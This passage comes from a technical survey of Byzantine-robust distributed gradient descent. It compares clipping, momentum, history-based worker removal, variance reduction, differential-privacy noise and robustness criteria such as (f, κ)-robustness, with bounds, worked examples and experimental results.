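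The best clipping radius τ balances two errors. Let ρ² be an upper bound on the expected squared distance between two honest vectors, and suppose that v is already within about ρ of the honest mean. The Byzantine workers can shift the output by about pτ. Clipping the honest vectors adds a bias of at most about ρ²/τ, because few of them lie far beyond the radius. The two errors are equal when τ = ρ/√p, and the squared error is then of order pρ². Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no rule given only ρ and p can improve on this order.

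Their theorem allows up to a tenth of the workers to be Byzantine. After l passes from any starting point v₀, the expected squared distance from the honest mean x̄ is at most

3(9.7p)ˡ E‖v₀ − x̄‖² + 4000pρ².

Each pass cuts the first term by about 80% when p = 0.02, but by only 3% when p = 0.1. The constant 4000 is also so large that, with p = 0.1, it permits an error of 20ρ, or 20 times the typical distance between two honest vectors. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to reduce the constants, so the theorem describes how the error scales rather than how large it will be.

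Farhadkhani and colleagues raise two further objections. The server must know the variance of the gradients in advance to choose the radius, and this is impractical. The limit of 1/9.7 on the share of Byzantine workers is also far below the theoretical maximum of one half.

### What clipping and worker momentum guarantee together

Worker momentum reduces the distance between honest vectors, and with it the permitted error. Karimireddy and colleagues use a weighted average, m = (1 − μ)g + μm_old, which is the decaying sum multiplied by 1 − μ. After the early rounds, ρ² is at most 2(1 − μ)s². Choosing μ closer to 1 brings the honest vectors closer together, but it also gives more weight to older gradients, which are less relevant to the current parameters.

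The proof limits the age of the gradients by setting 1 − μ = 8Lγ, where γ is the learning rate, so each worker in effect averages its last 1/(8Lγ) gradients. Over that many steps of length γ‖m‖, the parameters move by at most ‖m‖/(8L), so the true gradient changes by at most ‖m‖/8. The old gradients therefore still approximate the current one well.

With a suitable learning rate, the squared length of the true gradient, averaged over T rounds, is at most of order

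√(s²(1/n + p)/T).

This bound tends to zero as training continues, so the permanent error of the memoryless rules disappears. It requires a smooth loss and a bounded variance, but not the VN condition. However, the number of past gradients that each worker averages must grow in proportion to √T, so a run 100 times as long requires averaging ten times as many gradients.

Attackers still slow training down. Without them, the factor in brackets would be 1/n, so adding workers would always help. With 25 workers and p = 0.1, the factor rises from 0.04 to 0.14, and reaching the same bound takes 3.5 times as many rounds. With 1,000 workers and the same share of attackers, it takes about 100 times as many rounds as it would without them.

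Karimireddy and colleagues tested the combination on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, using 11 Byzantine workers for the "Fall of Empires" attack and five for the others. Momentum generally improved every rule they tried. Centered clipping did best in almost every case, and under the two subtle attacks it performed nearly as well as training without an attack. Both fractions of Byzantine workers exceed the theorem's limit, so the only support for these results is the experiment, in which they repeated each run only twice.

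They also varied the radius from 0.1 to 1,000, without momentum, and the final accuracy hardly changed. This makes the radius easy to choose, but it raises doubts about what the clipping contributed. In the subtle attacks, the false vectors are about as long as honest ones, so a radius of 1,000 probably clips nothing and the rule amounts to plain averaging. A few false vectors of that length can shift an average only slightly, so clipping matters more against longer ones.

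### ByzantineSGD: a record for each worker

A server can also keep the history itself and use it to remove workers. *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li, 2018) introduced ByzantineSGD, the first algorithm of this kind with optimal guarantees for convex losses. The server adds up all the gradients each worker has sent and removes any worker whose total is too far from the majority's.

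The method works because random errors and steady biases grow at different speeds. After T rounds, the sum of an honest worker's errors has a length of about s√T. A constant bias of length c adds up to cT. The table compares the two for s = 1 and c = 0.1:

| Rounds | Typical sum of honest errors | Sum of the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 2,500 | 50 | 250 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 |

In a single round, the bias is a tenth of the noise and no rule could detect it. If the server allows a cumulative deviation of 4√T after T rounds, it removes the worker after about 1,600 rounds. Halving the bias delays removal to about 6,400 rounds, but the attacker does less harm in each round. To stay within the limit for T rounds, a worker must keep its average bias below 4/√T, which tends to zero as T grows.

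The totals alone do not catch every attack, because a Byzantine worker could send errors that cancel over time but still hinder training. For example, it could push the parameter right whenever it is to the right of its starting point, and left whenever it is to the left. The server therefore keeps a second record for each worker, the sum of the inner products ⟨gᵢ,ₖ, wₖ − w₀⟩ between the worker's gradients and the model's displacement from its starting point. In this example, every false push changes that sum in the same direction.

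When the server removes a worker, it continues from the current parameters instead of starting again. Workers that pass both tests may still be Byzantine, but Alistarh and colleagues proved that the harm they can do is small. For a smooth convex loss, ignoring constants and logarithms, ByzantineSGD comes within ε of the minimum loss in

1/ε + 1/(nε²) + p²/ε² rounds.

The first two terms also apply to ordinary SGD without attackers. The third term follows from the limit on undetected bias. If each Byzantine worker's average bias is at most about 1/√T, the average over all workers is off by at most p/√T, which falls below ε once T exceeds p²/ε². Alistarh and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can avoid this term. With 100 workers and a small ε, a Byzantine share of 10% doubles the number of rounds, and a share of 40% multiplies it by 17.

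Each worker computes only one example's gradient per round, and the algorithm tolerates any share of Byzantine workers below one half. But the analysis requires a convex loss and a fixed bound on the error of every honest gradient, not just on its variance. Without that bound, a single honest gradient with a very large error could get its sender expelled.

### SafeguardSGD: histories for neural networks

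Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the idea to non-convex losses. Their algorithm, SafeguardSGD, adds up each worker's gradients over a short window of rounds and over a longer one, and starts both sums afresh when a window ends. In each round, the server takes these steps:

1. It adds each remaining worker's gradient, divided by the number of remaining workers, to that worker's two sums.
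2. For each window, it looks for a worker whose sum lies within a threshold D of the sums of more than half of all workers. This worker's sum serves as the reference.
3. It removes every worker whose sum lies more than 2D from the reference in either window. The removal takes effect in the next round.
4. It updates the model with the mean of the current gradients plus a little random noise.

The factor of two protects honest workers. The server chooses D so that honest sums almost certainly lie within D of one another. More than half of the workers have sums within D of the reference, so at least one of these workers is honest. Every other honest sum is within D of that worker's sum, and therefore within 2D of the reference. Honest sums drift apart in proportion to the square root of the elapsed time, so D grows as the square root of the window's length, up to logarithmic factors.

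Allen-Zhu and colleagues proved that the model reaches an approximate local minimum, a point where the true gradient has length at most ε and the loss curves downwards by at most √ε in any direction. This is stronger than the earlier theorems, which allow the model to end at a saddle point. The added noise helps the model leave saddle points. As in several earlier results, the guarantee covers a constant fraction of the rounds, and the server does not identify which ones.

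Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of rounds SafeguardSGD needs is d(p² + 1/n)/ε⁴ times the amount by which the loss can fall. If the goal is only a small gradient, the factor d disappears, and the server needs only one window and no added noise. Centered clipping with momentum needs a number of rounds proportional to p + 1/n to reach an equally small gradient, which is ten times as many when p = 0.1 and there are many workers. SafeguardSGD needs fewer rounds because it relies on a stronger assumption, which is again a bound on the error of every honest gradient. If only the variance is bounded, attackers can imitate rare large gradients, as they do in the lower bound for memoryless rules.

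Karimireddy and colleagues consider the assumption unrealistic and note that it excludes even normally distributed noise. Allen-Zhu and colleagues partly answer this in their paper, where they say that their results also hold, up to logarithmic factors, if large errors are as rare as under a normal distribution. The objection still applies to noise with heavier tails, which Karimireddy and colleagues say is common in deep learning.

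A more practical weakness is the delay in step 3, which lets a Byzantine worker's gradient enter the average in the round that exposes it. Karimireddy and colleagues exploited this with ten workers, four of which sent random vectors with a standard deviation of 10⁸. SafeguardSGD removed the four one round too late and training did not recover, while centered clipping withstood the attack. The fault lies in the algorithm as written and is simple to fix. Allen-Zhu and colleagues, who assume that no submitted gradient is extremely long, suggest an extra check to discard those far from the majority.

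SafeguardSGD also needs tuning. According to Karimireddy and colleagues, its designers used different thresholds against different attacks, but a real attacker can change tactics after the thresholds are set. Karimireddy and colleagues kept the radius for centered clipping at 100 in almost all their experiments. Allen-Zhu and colleagues report that SafeguardSGD generally trained faster and more accurately than the earlier defences they tested, including against attacks they had designed to slow it down.

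### Variance reduction and newer forms of momentum

Momentum averages over gradients from slightly outdated parameters. *Variance reduction* corrects for this by computing gradients at two successive sets of parameters on the same batch. Sampling noise affects both gradients in much the same way, so their difference is a precise estimate of how the true gradient has changed. Karimireddy and colleagues have each worker add this difference to its momentum before including the new gradient. The bound on the average squared gradient after T rounds then falls as T^(−2/3) instead of T^(−1/2), so reducing it by a factor of 100 takes 1,000 times as many rounds instead of 10,000. But each worker must compute two gradients per round, and the proof also requires the gradients on individual batches to change smoothly.

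*Variance Reduction is an Antidote to Byzantines* (2022) develops this approach for workers with a fixed set of examples. In its algorithm, Byz-VR-MARINA, each worker usually computes the change in its gradient on a small batch and adds it to the server's last output. In a small random share of rounds, the workers instead compute gradients on all their data. As the parameters settle, the changes shrink and the noise vanishes. If all honest workers have the same data, their vectors then coincide, so Byzantine workers can't disguise their vectors as normal variation, and the true gradient can become as small as desired.

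*Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (2026) combines momentum with compression, in which each worker sends only the largest tenth of its vector's entries. Its methods smooth the gradients twice, and one also uses variance reduction. The experiments compare these methods with Byz-VR-MARINA on CIFAR-10, using three aggregation rules and four attacks. At most four of the 20 workers are Byzantine, and the data are split evenly, so the conditions are milder than in many earlier tests.

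Another variation is to normalise the step. Yang and colleagues introduced this for large batches, rescaling the aggregated vector to a fixed length so that attackers cannot make a step too long or too short. Rescaling does not correct the direction, so if an attack leaves a very short aggregate that points the wrong way, a nearly harmless step becomes a full-sized one. Normalisation therefore depends on momentum or large batches to keep the direction right.

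### When identities change or data differ

All these methods assume that the same workers are Byzantine in every round. If different workers can be Byzantine in each round, the attacker in problem B can spread the low values evenly over all 240 workers, which makes the records look the same as in problem A. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that their lower bound then applies to every method, with or without memory.

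An attacker can achieve something similar by changing identities. In the ByzantineSGD example, the server needed 1,600 rounds to detect a small bias. A worker that re-registers under a new name every 1,000 rounds starts each time with an empty record and is never caught. Registering participants in advance prevents this but conflicts with the purpose of systems that anyone may join or leave.

Faults that come and go cause the opposite problem. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) studies workers that switch between honest and Byzantine behaviour, and notes that a worker's past errors can still affect its submissions after it becomes honest. An old gradient keeps more than 1% of its initial weight for 43 rounds with μ = 0.9 and for 458 rounds with μ = 0.99. If a hardware fault produces one gradient 10⁸ times too long, a worker with μ = 0.9 needs about 175 rounds before the error shrinks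 to the length of a normal gradient, and a NaN never fades. A worker that recovers from a fault should therefore clear its momentum.

Differences in data are harder to handle. If a hospital treats unusual patients, its gradients differ from the average in the same direction round after round, so the accumulated difference grows in proportion to T, as it would under a persistent attack. A server that keeps its threshold proportional to √T will eventually expel the hospital, while one that raises the threshold in proportion to T will also tolerate a steady bias from an attacker.

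Momentum has the same limitation, because it reduces random noise but not lasting differences. Suppose that noise contributes 100 to the squared VN ratio and differences in data contribute 10. With μ = 0.9 and constant gradients, the noise contribution falls to about 5, but the data contribution stays at 10, so no choice of μ can bring the total below 10.

The convergence bound for Byz-VR-MARINA has a corresponding error floor. Let ζ² measure how much the honest workers' true gradients differ, p the share of workers that are Byzantine, r the share of rounds in which workers use all their data, and c the robustness constant of the aggregation rule. In the simplest case, the theorem's upper bound on the squared gradient length cannot fall below 12cpζ²/r. With c = 1, a tenth of the workers Byzantine and full gradients in one round out of ten, this is 12ζ². The floor is zero when the workers'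 data are identical or no worker is Byzantine, but more training rounds do not lower it.

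## Privacy noise and the condition

Momentum and larger batches lower the VN ratio, but workers raise it when they add random noise to their gradients to hide individual training examples from the server. The total variance of this noise grows with the number of parameters, so the VN condition is hardest to meet for large models.

### Differential privacy at each worker

Guerraoui and colleagues assume that the server is *honest but curious*. It aggregates correctly but may also analyse the gradients to learn about the workers' data. *Differential privacy* limits what it can learn. Let M be a random procedure that turns a batch into a message. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two batches A and B that differ in one example and any set O of possible messages,

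P[M(A) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · P[M(B) ∈ O] + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure. With ε = 0.1 and δ close to zero, replacing one example raises the probability of any message by at most about 10.5%, so the server can hardly tell whether a particular patient's record was in the batch.

An honest worker can meet this definition with the *Gaussian mechanism*:

1. It clips each example's gradient, shortening it to length C if it is longer.
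2. It averages the b clipped gradients. Replacing one example moves this average by at most 2C/b.
3. It adds an independent, normally distributed number to every coordinate, with standard deviation σₚ = 2C√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/(bε).

The change of 2C/b could lie in any direction, so every coordinate needs the full amount of noise. The total noise variance is therefore dσₚ², which grows with d even though the change it hides does not.

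### What the noise does to the VN ratio

The privacy noise is independent of the sampling noise, so their variances add up. The VN condition becomes

√(s² + 8dC² ln(1.25/δ)/(ε²b²)) / ‖g‖ < k(n, f).

Guerraoui and colleagues assume that no gradient is longer than C, so ‖g‖ is at most C. Privacy noise alone then makes the variance-to-norm ratio at least √(8d ln(1.25/δ))/(εb).

For MDA, let p = f/n and c = ε/√ln(1.25/δ). MDA's published tolerance constant is (1 − p)/(√8 p), so the condition can hold only if

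√(8d)/(cb) ≤ (1 − p)/(√8 p), which rearranges to p ≤ cb/(8√d + cb).

At a fixed privacy level, the tolerable share of Byzantine workers is thus of order b/(√d + b). For Krum, Bulyan, the median and Meamed, k is at most of order 1/√n, so by the same steps the batch size b must grow at least as fast as √(nd).

The image classifier ResNet-50 has 25.6 million parameters, so √d is about 5,060. Guerraoui and colleagues conclude that training it needs batches of more than 5,000, which they call clearly impractical. That figure leaves out the constants. The table includes them for 51 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, with δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 1, the weakest privacy that the formula for σₚ allows.

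| Rule | Smallest batch per worker for ResNet-50 |
|---|---|
| MDA | 47,000 |
| Trimmed mean | 63,000 |
| Phocas (corrected constant) | 188,000 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 335,000 |
| Meamed | 1.1 million |
| Krum and Bulyan | 1.3 million |

With batches of 5,000, MDA could tolerate only 3.2% of workers being Byzantine. It would need about 1,200 workers to tolerate a single Byzantine one if the batch size were 128.

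Better constants reduce the required batch size. The alternative bound for Krum lowers its batch to about 160,000. For the median, the constant for normally distributed noise, about 2.5, is a reasonable approximation because the privacy noise is normal and far larger than the sampling noise. It gives a batch of about 21,000. Both improvements remove the factor √n but not the factor √d.

### A theorem for every resilient rule

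Guerraoui and colleagues also proved a result that does not depend on any rule's tolerance constant. Suppose that the loss is smooth and strongly convex, the learning rate falls as 1/t, and the rule is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient in every round. After T rounds with privacy noise, the expected loss exceeds the minimum by an amount of order

d log(1/δ)/(Tb²ε²).

Without privacy noise, the excess is of order 1/T whatever the size of the model.

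The upper bound holds for every resilient rule because the proof uses only the two conditions in the definition of resilience, applied to the one-step inequality for smooth losses. For a strongly convex loss, ‖g‖² is at least a constant multiple of the remaining excess loss, so each step removes a fraction of that excess on average. The bound on E‖F‖² now includes dσₚ², which is why the upper bound depends on d.

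The matching lower bound comes from a single example, in which the task is to estimate the mean of some data and a hypothetical rule always outputs one honest worker's gradient. After T rounds, the server has T noisy observations of the mean, and no method can use them to estimate the mean with an error below the bound. The upper bound therefore cannot be improved for all resilient rules at once, but a rule that averaged many honest gradients would have a smaller error.

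The growth with d also occurs without an attack. If all n workers are honest and the server averages their gradients, the average still has a noise variance of dσₚ²/n, so privacy noise alone accounts for much of what the theorem measures.

### The phishing experiment

To test the combination, Guerraoui and colleagues added privacy noise to the phishing experiment described earlier, in which five of 11 workers attack a server that uses MDA. The attacks were "A Little Is Enough" and "Fall of Empires". The model is a logistic regression with 69 parameters, trained on 8,400 examples. The researchers clipped gradients to a length of 0.01, set δ to 10⁻⁶ and repeated each setting five times.

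| Batch size | Privacy noise alone | Attack alone | Noise and attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Training suffers significantly | Training suffers | Training suffers |
| 50 | Minimum loss within 50 steps | Minimum loss within 100 steps | MDA protects noticeably less well |
| 500 | Minimum loss reached | Minimum loss reached | Minimum loss reached |

The results for batches of 50 are the clearest evidence of a conflict, because training succeeded with either problem alone but not with both. They also agree with the theory, since for any ε below 1, the privacy noise in a batch of 50 gives a single gradient a VN ratio of at least 1.8, about four times MDA's limit of 0.42.

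Batches of 500 solved the problem, but the 11 workers then process 5,500 examples per step, almost two thirds of the training set. Guerraoui and colleagues also found that the model got worse gradually as privacy noise increased, which they attribute to the convex loss.

### Does a failed condition prove a conflict?

The VN condition is sufficient but not necessary, so its failure under privacy noise does not prove that privacy and resilience conflict. Guerraoui and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe the incompatibility as an antagonism that may be hard to resolve in practice rather than a strict impossibility.

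For the rules studied, however, the problem affects the rules themselves as well as their proofs. By the earlier estimate for seven workers, two of them Byzantine, attackers can shift MDA's output by about 0.4s, so they can reverse the average update once the VN ratio exceeds about 2.5. For ResNet-50 with batches of 128, the privacy noise alone puts the ratio above 400. The argument does not establish whether a different rule could avoid the factor √d.

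In their follow-up paper, Guerraoui and colleagues first strengthen the negative result. Privacy noise never vanishes near a stationary point, so no rule can meet the original VN condition everywhere, however large the batches are. They then use their relaxed version of the condition, which applies only where the norm of the true gradient exceeds a threshold η.

They also reduce the noise. A worker that draws b examples at random from m leaves most of them out, and this uncertainty already gives some privacy. With 60,000 examples, batches of 1,000, ε = 0.2 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the worker needs only about a sixteenth of the noise in the basic formula. Even then, the relaxed condition can hold only if

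η² ≥ 4dC² ln(1.25b/(mδ)) / (k²bm(e^ε − 1)),

so the squared threshold still grows in proportion to d.

The guarantee is weak for a realistic model. Guerraoui and colleagues trained a network with 79,510 parameters on Fashion-MNIST, using 15 workers and clipping gradients to a length of 2. For MDA with three Byzantine workers and the settings above, the privacy noise raises the threshold to at least about 1.2, so the theorem covers only gradients with lengths between about 1.2 and 2.

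Training often did better than this suggests. In most settings, batches of at least 1,000 matched the accuracy that batches of about 50 reached without Byzantine workers. But when six Byzantine workers used the "A Little Is Enough" attack and ε was 0.05, accuracy stayed well below 60% even with batches of 1,500. The same model reached 84–85% without noise or attacks.

These values of ε apply to a single step. Under the simplest accounting, the values add up, so 300 steps at ε = 0.2 give a total of 60, which guarantees almost no privacy. More careful accounting gives a smaller total, but the guarantee for the whole run can still be weak even when ε per step is low.

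### The trade-off between privacy, robustness and accuracy

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, set ε for everything a worker sends during the whole run. Each worker holds m examples, and ζ² again measures how much the honest workers' true gradients differ. They proved that the excess loss of any private and robust algorithm is at least of the order of the sum of three parts, ignoring logarithms:

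| Cause of the error | Size |
|---|---|
| Privacy alone | d/(ε²nm²) |
| Robustness alone | (f/n)ζ² |
| Privacy and robustness together | (f/n)/(ε²m²) |

The following example explains the joint error term. Suppose that one worker holds a private dataset, f workers hold only the value −1, and the remaining n − f − 1 hold only +1. Any n − f of these workers could be the honest ones, so a robust algorithm must be accurate for every such group. Its output must therefore track the private dataset's mean to some extent, but differential privacy limits how accurately it can do so, which puts a lower bound on the algorithm's error. The argument works with a single parameter, so the joint error term does not contain d.

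For a model with more parameters than Byzantine workers, the error term due to privacy and Byzantine resilience jointly is smaller than the term due to privacy alone. For ResNet-50 with f = 12, it is smaller by a factor of about two million. The 2021 conclusion was very different, and Allouah and colleagues attribute it to reliance on (α, f)-Byzantine resilience, a restrictive sufficient condition. The follow-up paper by Guerraoui and colleagues now opens with a note that describes the paper's model as restrictive and refers readers to the newer analysis.

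To show that an algorithm can reach the lower bound, Allouah and colleagues combined clipping, Gaussian noise and worker momentum with a new aggregation rule, *smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging* (SMEA). Like MDA, SMEA examines every group of n − f vectors and averages the most compact one, but it measures a group's spread by its largest variance in any direction. Privacy noise is equally strong in all directions, so its true variance in any one of them is σₚ², compared with dσₚ² in total. This means an attacker who hides in the noise gains much less. With the coordinate-wise or geometric median, the known upper bound on the error from combining privacy and robustness has an extra factor of d, which makes it about f times the error from privacy alone.

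For smooth, strongly convex losses, the algorithm's error matches the lower bound up to a logarithmic factor. The error depends on how many examples each worker has, but not on the batch size or the number of rounds. Longer runs average out more noise, but they also require more noise in each round to stay within a fixed privacy budget, and the two effects cancel.

SMEA is impractical for all but small systems, because 51 workers with f = 12 form about 1.6 × 10¹¹ groups. Allouah and colleagues tested it only in small experiments and left a faster version to future work. Their result shows that privacy and robustness are compatible in principle, but the computation required grows exponentially with f.

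The conflict between privacy and robustness also depends on who is not allowed to see the data. Allouah and colleagues cite work in which the server is trusted and privacy is required only of the finished model. In that setting, the two help each other.

These bounds concern the loss on the training data. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*, studied the generalisation error, the gap between the loss on training data and on new data. Adding privacy noise widens this gap when the noise is weak but narrows it when the noise is already strong. A model with a smaller gap is not necessarily better, since a model that has learned nothing has no gap.

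### Adding the noise after aggregation

Another way to avoid the conflict is to hide the gradients with cryptography and add noise only to the result, so the honest gradients keep their original spread when the rule compares them. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) presents such a protocol for networks without a server. The protocol uses *secure multi-party computation*, in which participants jointly calculate a result without seeing each other's inputs.

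Giskard finds the coordinate-wise median by counting. For each parameter, it repeats these steps:

1. The protocol announces a test value, starting in the middle of the allowed range.
2. Each participant answers 1 if its own number is at or below the test value and 0 otherwise. It splits the answer into random-looking shares and sends them to a small committee.
3. The committees check that every hidden answer is 0 or 1, replace invalid ones with 0, and add up the answers through a tree of further committees.
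4. The top committee adds noise to the total and reveals only this noisy count. If more than half of the numbers lie at or below the test value, the search continues in the lower half of the range, and otherwise in the upper half.

In the seven-worker example, a test value of 0 gives a count of 2, so the median must be higher than 0. A test value of 1 gives a count of 5, so the median must be at most 1, and further tests narrow the range around 0.9. A Byzantine participant can change each count by at most one, whatever value it claims to hold. The cryptography requires f to be less than n/4, so the real protocol would need at least nine participants to tolerate two Byzantine ones.

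Touat and colleagues compared this approach with noise at each worker on EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters. They simulated the aggregation without the cryptography, using 11,850 participants, 24% of them Byzantine. Giskard was the most accurate method in 11 of 12 combinations of attack and privacy level. Under the "Fall of Empires" attack with ε = 100, it reached 63.1% accuracy, while the median with noise at each worker reached 10%. But these privacy levels are weak. Even ε = 10, at which Giskard also did well against some attacks, allows probabilities to differ by a factor of about 22,000. The guarantee is stronger in another respect, because it covers a participant's entire dataset and not just one example.

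Communication is a larger obstacle. With 10% of participants Byzantine, Touat and colleagues calculate that the busiest participant would send and receive 392 GB in a network of 1,000 and 1.99 TB in a network of a million. Giskard scales well compared with a design that has a single committee, which needs up to 722 times as much data per participant. But these figures are for computing the median of one number per participant, and the amount of data grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

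Giskard also has the median's weakness when participants hold different kinds of data. In a test on MNIST without privacy noise, a quarter of the 100 participants were Byzantine, and about half of all participants took at least 75% of their examples from one digit. The "Fall of Empires" attack reduced the accuracy of Giskard's median to 18%. CAF, a rule that filters vectors by their covariance, reached 97% in the same test, but Touat and colleagues consider its calculations too demanding to run under secure computation.

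## Later criteria that bound the error without the condition

The older proofs guarantee the direction of a rule's average output. They need the VN condition because even a small error can reverse that direction when the true gradient is small. Two later criteria instead bound the distance between the output and the average of the honest vectors. Whether a rule meets them does not depend on the model, the data or the stage of training, so an engineer can check the rule before training begins.

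### Distance from the honest average

Farhadkhani and colleagues introduced *(f, λ)-resilient averaging* in 2022. Take any n vectors x₁, …, xₙ and any group S of n − f of them, with mean x̄. A rule F meets the criterion if

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖ ≤ λ · (largest distance between two vectors in S).

The server does not know which workers are honest, so the inequality must hold for every group of this size. A year later, Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, replaced the group's diameter with its variance. A rule is *(f, κ)-robust* if, for every such group,

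‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (1/(n − f)) Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖², with the sum over S.

Smaller values of λ and κ are better. Neither definition mentions the true gradient.

For seven workers and f = 2, the best published bound for Krum is κ ≤ 9.7. The usual honest gradients have a mean of 0.98 and a standard deviation of 0.23, so Krum's output lies within √9.7 × 0.23 = 0.72 of that mean and is therefore positive. The scattered honest gradients (4, 2, 1, −0.5 and −1.5) have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.92. The guarantee still holds for them, but it only places the output between −5 and 7.

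The two criteria are related because a group's squared diameter is at least twice its variance and at most 2(n − f) times its variance. An (f, κ)-robust rule therefore has λ ≤ √(κ/2), and a resilient averaging rule has κ ≤ 2(n − f)λ². The second conversion can be very loose when there are many workers.

No rule can make either constant arbitrarily small. Suppose five of the seven workers send 0 and two send 1. If the five zeros are the honest group, its variance is zero, so the rule must output 0. But the honest group might be both ones and three of the zeros, with a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.24. The squared error is then 0.16, so κ is at least 0.16/0.24 = 2/3. With n − f zeros and f ones, the same argument gives the lower bounds λ ≥ f/(n − f) and κ ≥ f/(n − 2f).

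### The convergence theorem for momentums

Farhadkhani and colleagues combined resilient averaging with worker momentum. Their theorem assumes that the loss is L-smooth and that honest gradients are unbiased, with a standard deviation of at most s everywhere. All honest workers sample the same distribution, and f can be any number below n/2. The learning rate γ is constant and proportional to 1/√T for a run of T rounds, with momentum coefficient μ = √(1 − 24γL). At the end, the server picks one of the T models at random. For large enough T, its expected squared gradient is at most

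2√(A s² (6912Lλ²(n − f) + 288L/(n − f)) / T) + a term of order T^(−3/2),

where A = 8(Q(w₁) − min Q) + ‖∇Q(w₁)‖²/(2L) measures how far the starting point is from a solution. The bound tends to zero as T grows, and the theorem has no VN condition.

The proof tracks two errors. *Drift* is the distance between one honest worker's momentum and the honest average, and Byzantine workers find it harder to hide when drift is small. *Deviation* is the distance between that average and the current true gradient. As in the analysis of centered clipping, raising μ reduces drift but increases deviation. With μ = 0.9 and 39 honest workers, the expected squared drift eventually falls to at most about 0.11s². The loss alone does not show how the two errors balance, so the proof tracks twice the loss plus a multiple of the squared deviation.

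In the bound, 288L/(n − f) is the ordinary noise from averaging over honest workers, and 6912Lλ²(n − f) is the extra error from tolerating Byzantine ones. For 51 workers and f = 12, the published λ is 0.62 for MDA, 2.2 for Krum and, in a large model, 8.2 for the coordinate-wise median. For Krum and both kinds of median, the theorem suggests that adding workers slows training, even if the number of Byzantine workers stays the same. Farhadkhani and colleagues attribute this to these rules' lack of averaging.

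The factor n − f comes from the proof, which bounds the largest distance between honest workers by the sum of all their deviations. Using the later criterion, based on κ, Allouah and colleagues obtain a similar theorem in which 1728Lκ replaces 6912Lλ²(n − f), so the extra factor disappears. For Krum with 51 workers and f = 12, this makes the noise part of the bound about nine times smaller, although the algorithm is the same.

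Farhadkhani and colleagues tested six resilient rules in 7,560 runs on small image classifiers. With five Byzantine workers (out of 15 on MNIST and 25 on CIFAR-10) and momentum μ = 0.99, all the resilient rules they ran came close to attack-free accuracy under each of four attacks. Without momentum, the "A Little Is Enough" attack did visible damage. With seven of 15 workers Byzantine, the largest possible minority, good results required μ = 0.999 and more training steps.

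### From κ back to the VN condition

*Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) credits *Fixing by Mixing* with showing that (f, κ)-robustness implies (α, f)-Byzantine resilience. A short calculation, not taken from either paper, shows how much noise this implication allows.

Let S be a group of n − f honest workers, chosen before they compute their gradients. Their gradients are independent with mean g and variance s², so the average x̄ also has mean g, and the expected variance within the group is slightly below s². Then

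‖E[F] − g‖ = ‖E[F − x̄]‖ ≤ √(E‖F − x̄‖²) ≤ √κ · s.

The expected output lies within √κ standard deviations of the true gradient. The ball argument from the original theory then shows that the direction condition holds with sin α = √κ · s/‖g‖ whenever the VN ratio is below 1/√κ, so every (f, κ)-robust rule has a tolerance constant k of at least 1/√κ. The moment condition needs no extra assumption because the output's length is at most a fixed multiple of the honest gradients' total length.

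For Krum, Bareilles and colleagues prove κ ≤ (√2 + 1)²(n − f)/(n − 2f). With 51 workers and f = 12, the bound is 8.4, so k is about 0.34, compared with 0.043 in the original analysis.

The two figures are for slightly different versions of Krum. Blanchard and colleagues score each gradient on its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, while Bareilles and colleagues use one more and describe the two versions as the same. Farhadkhani and colleagues call the version with the extra neighbour Krum* and point out that it works for any f below n/2. In the seven-worker example, the extra neighbour changes the output from 1.1 to 1.0. The alternative bound derived earlier for the original Krum also gives 0.34, so the change of rule explains almost none of the improvement.

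### How small κ is for each rule

Any number above a valid κ is also valid, so a published κ may overstate the rule's worst-case error because the proof is loose. Bareilles and colleagues therefore define the *robustness coefficient* κ* as the smallest valid κ. It is the largest possible ratio of squared error to variance, over all sets of n vectors and all groups of n − f vectors within them. Proving that a κ holds for every input gives an upper bound on κ*, and computing the ratio for a single input gives a lower bound.

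They leave the coefficients of the trimmed mean, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median as an open problem. The first two can be found using the fact that if a share q of some numbers has an average δ below the overall mean, then δ² is at most (1 − q)/q times the variance.

- *Trimmed mean.* As shown earlier, each coordinate of the output lies between the means of the n − 2f lowest and the n − 2f highest honest values. Each of these groups is a share q = (n − 2f)/(n − f) of the honest values, so the squared error is at most f/(n − 2f) times the variance. Adding up the coordinates gives κ* = f/(n − 2f), which is exactly the universal lower bound.
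- *Coordinate-wise median, for odd n.* If the median is below the honest mean, at least (n + 1)/2 − f honest values are at or below the median. The same inequality gives κ* ≤ (n − 1)/(n − 2f + 1). To reach this value with 51 workers and f = 12, let 14 honest workers send 0, 25 send 1 and all the Byzantine workers send 0.

For the geometric median, the earlier distance argument gives κ ≤ 4((n − f)/(n − 2f))² when the honest average replaces the true gradient. The table compares these results with the formulas in *Fixing by Mixing*, which leave out numerical constants. The last two columns are for 51 workers and f = 12.

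| Rule | κ in *Fixing by Mixing*, without constants | Upper bound on κ* | k = 1/√κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal lower bound | f/(n − 2f) | At least 0.44 | At most 1.5 |
| Trimmed mean | (f/(n − 2f)) · (1 + f/(n − 2f)) | 0.44 (exact) | 1.5 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (1 + f/(n − 2f))² | 1.8 (exact) | 0.75 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 39 | Not listed | 5.3 | 0.43 |
| Geometric median | (1 + f/(n − 2f))² | 8.3 | 0.35 |
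| Krum | 1 + f/(n − 2f) | 8.4 | 0.34 |
| MDA | Not listed | 30 (converted from λ) | 0.18 |

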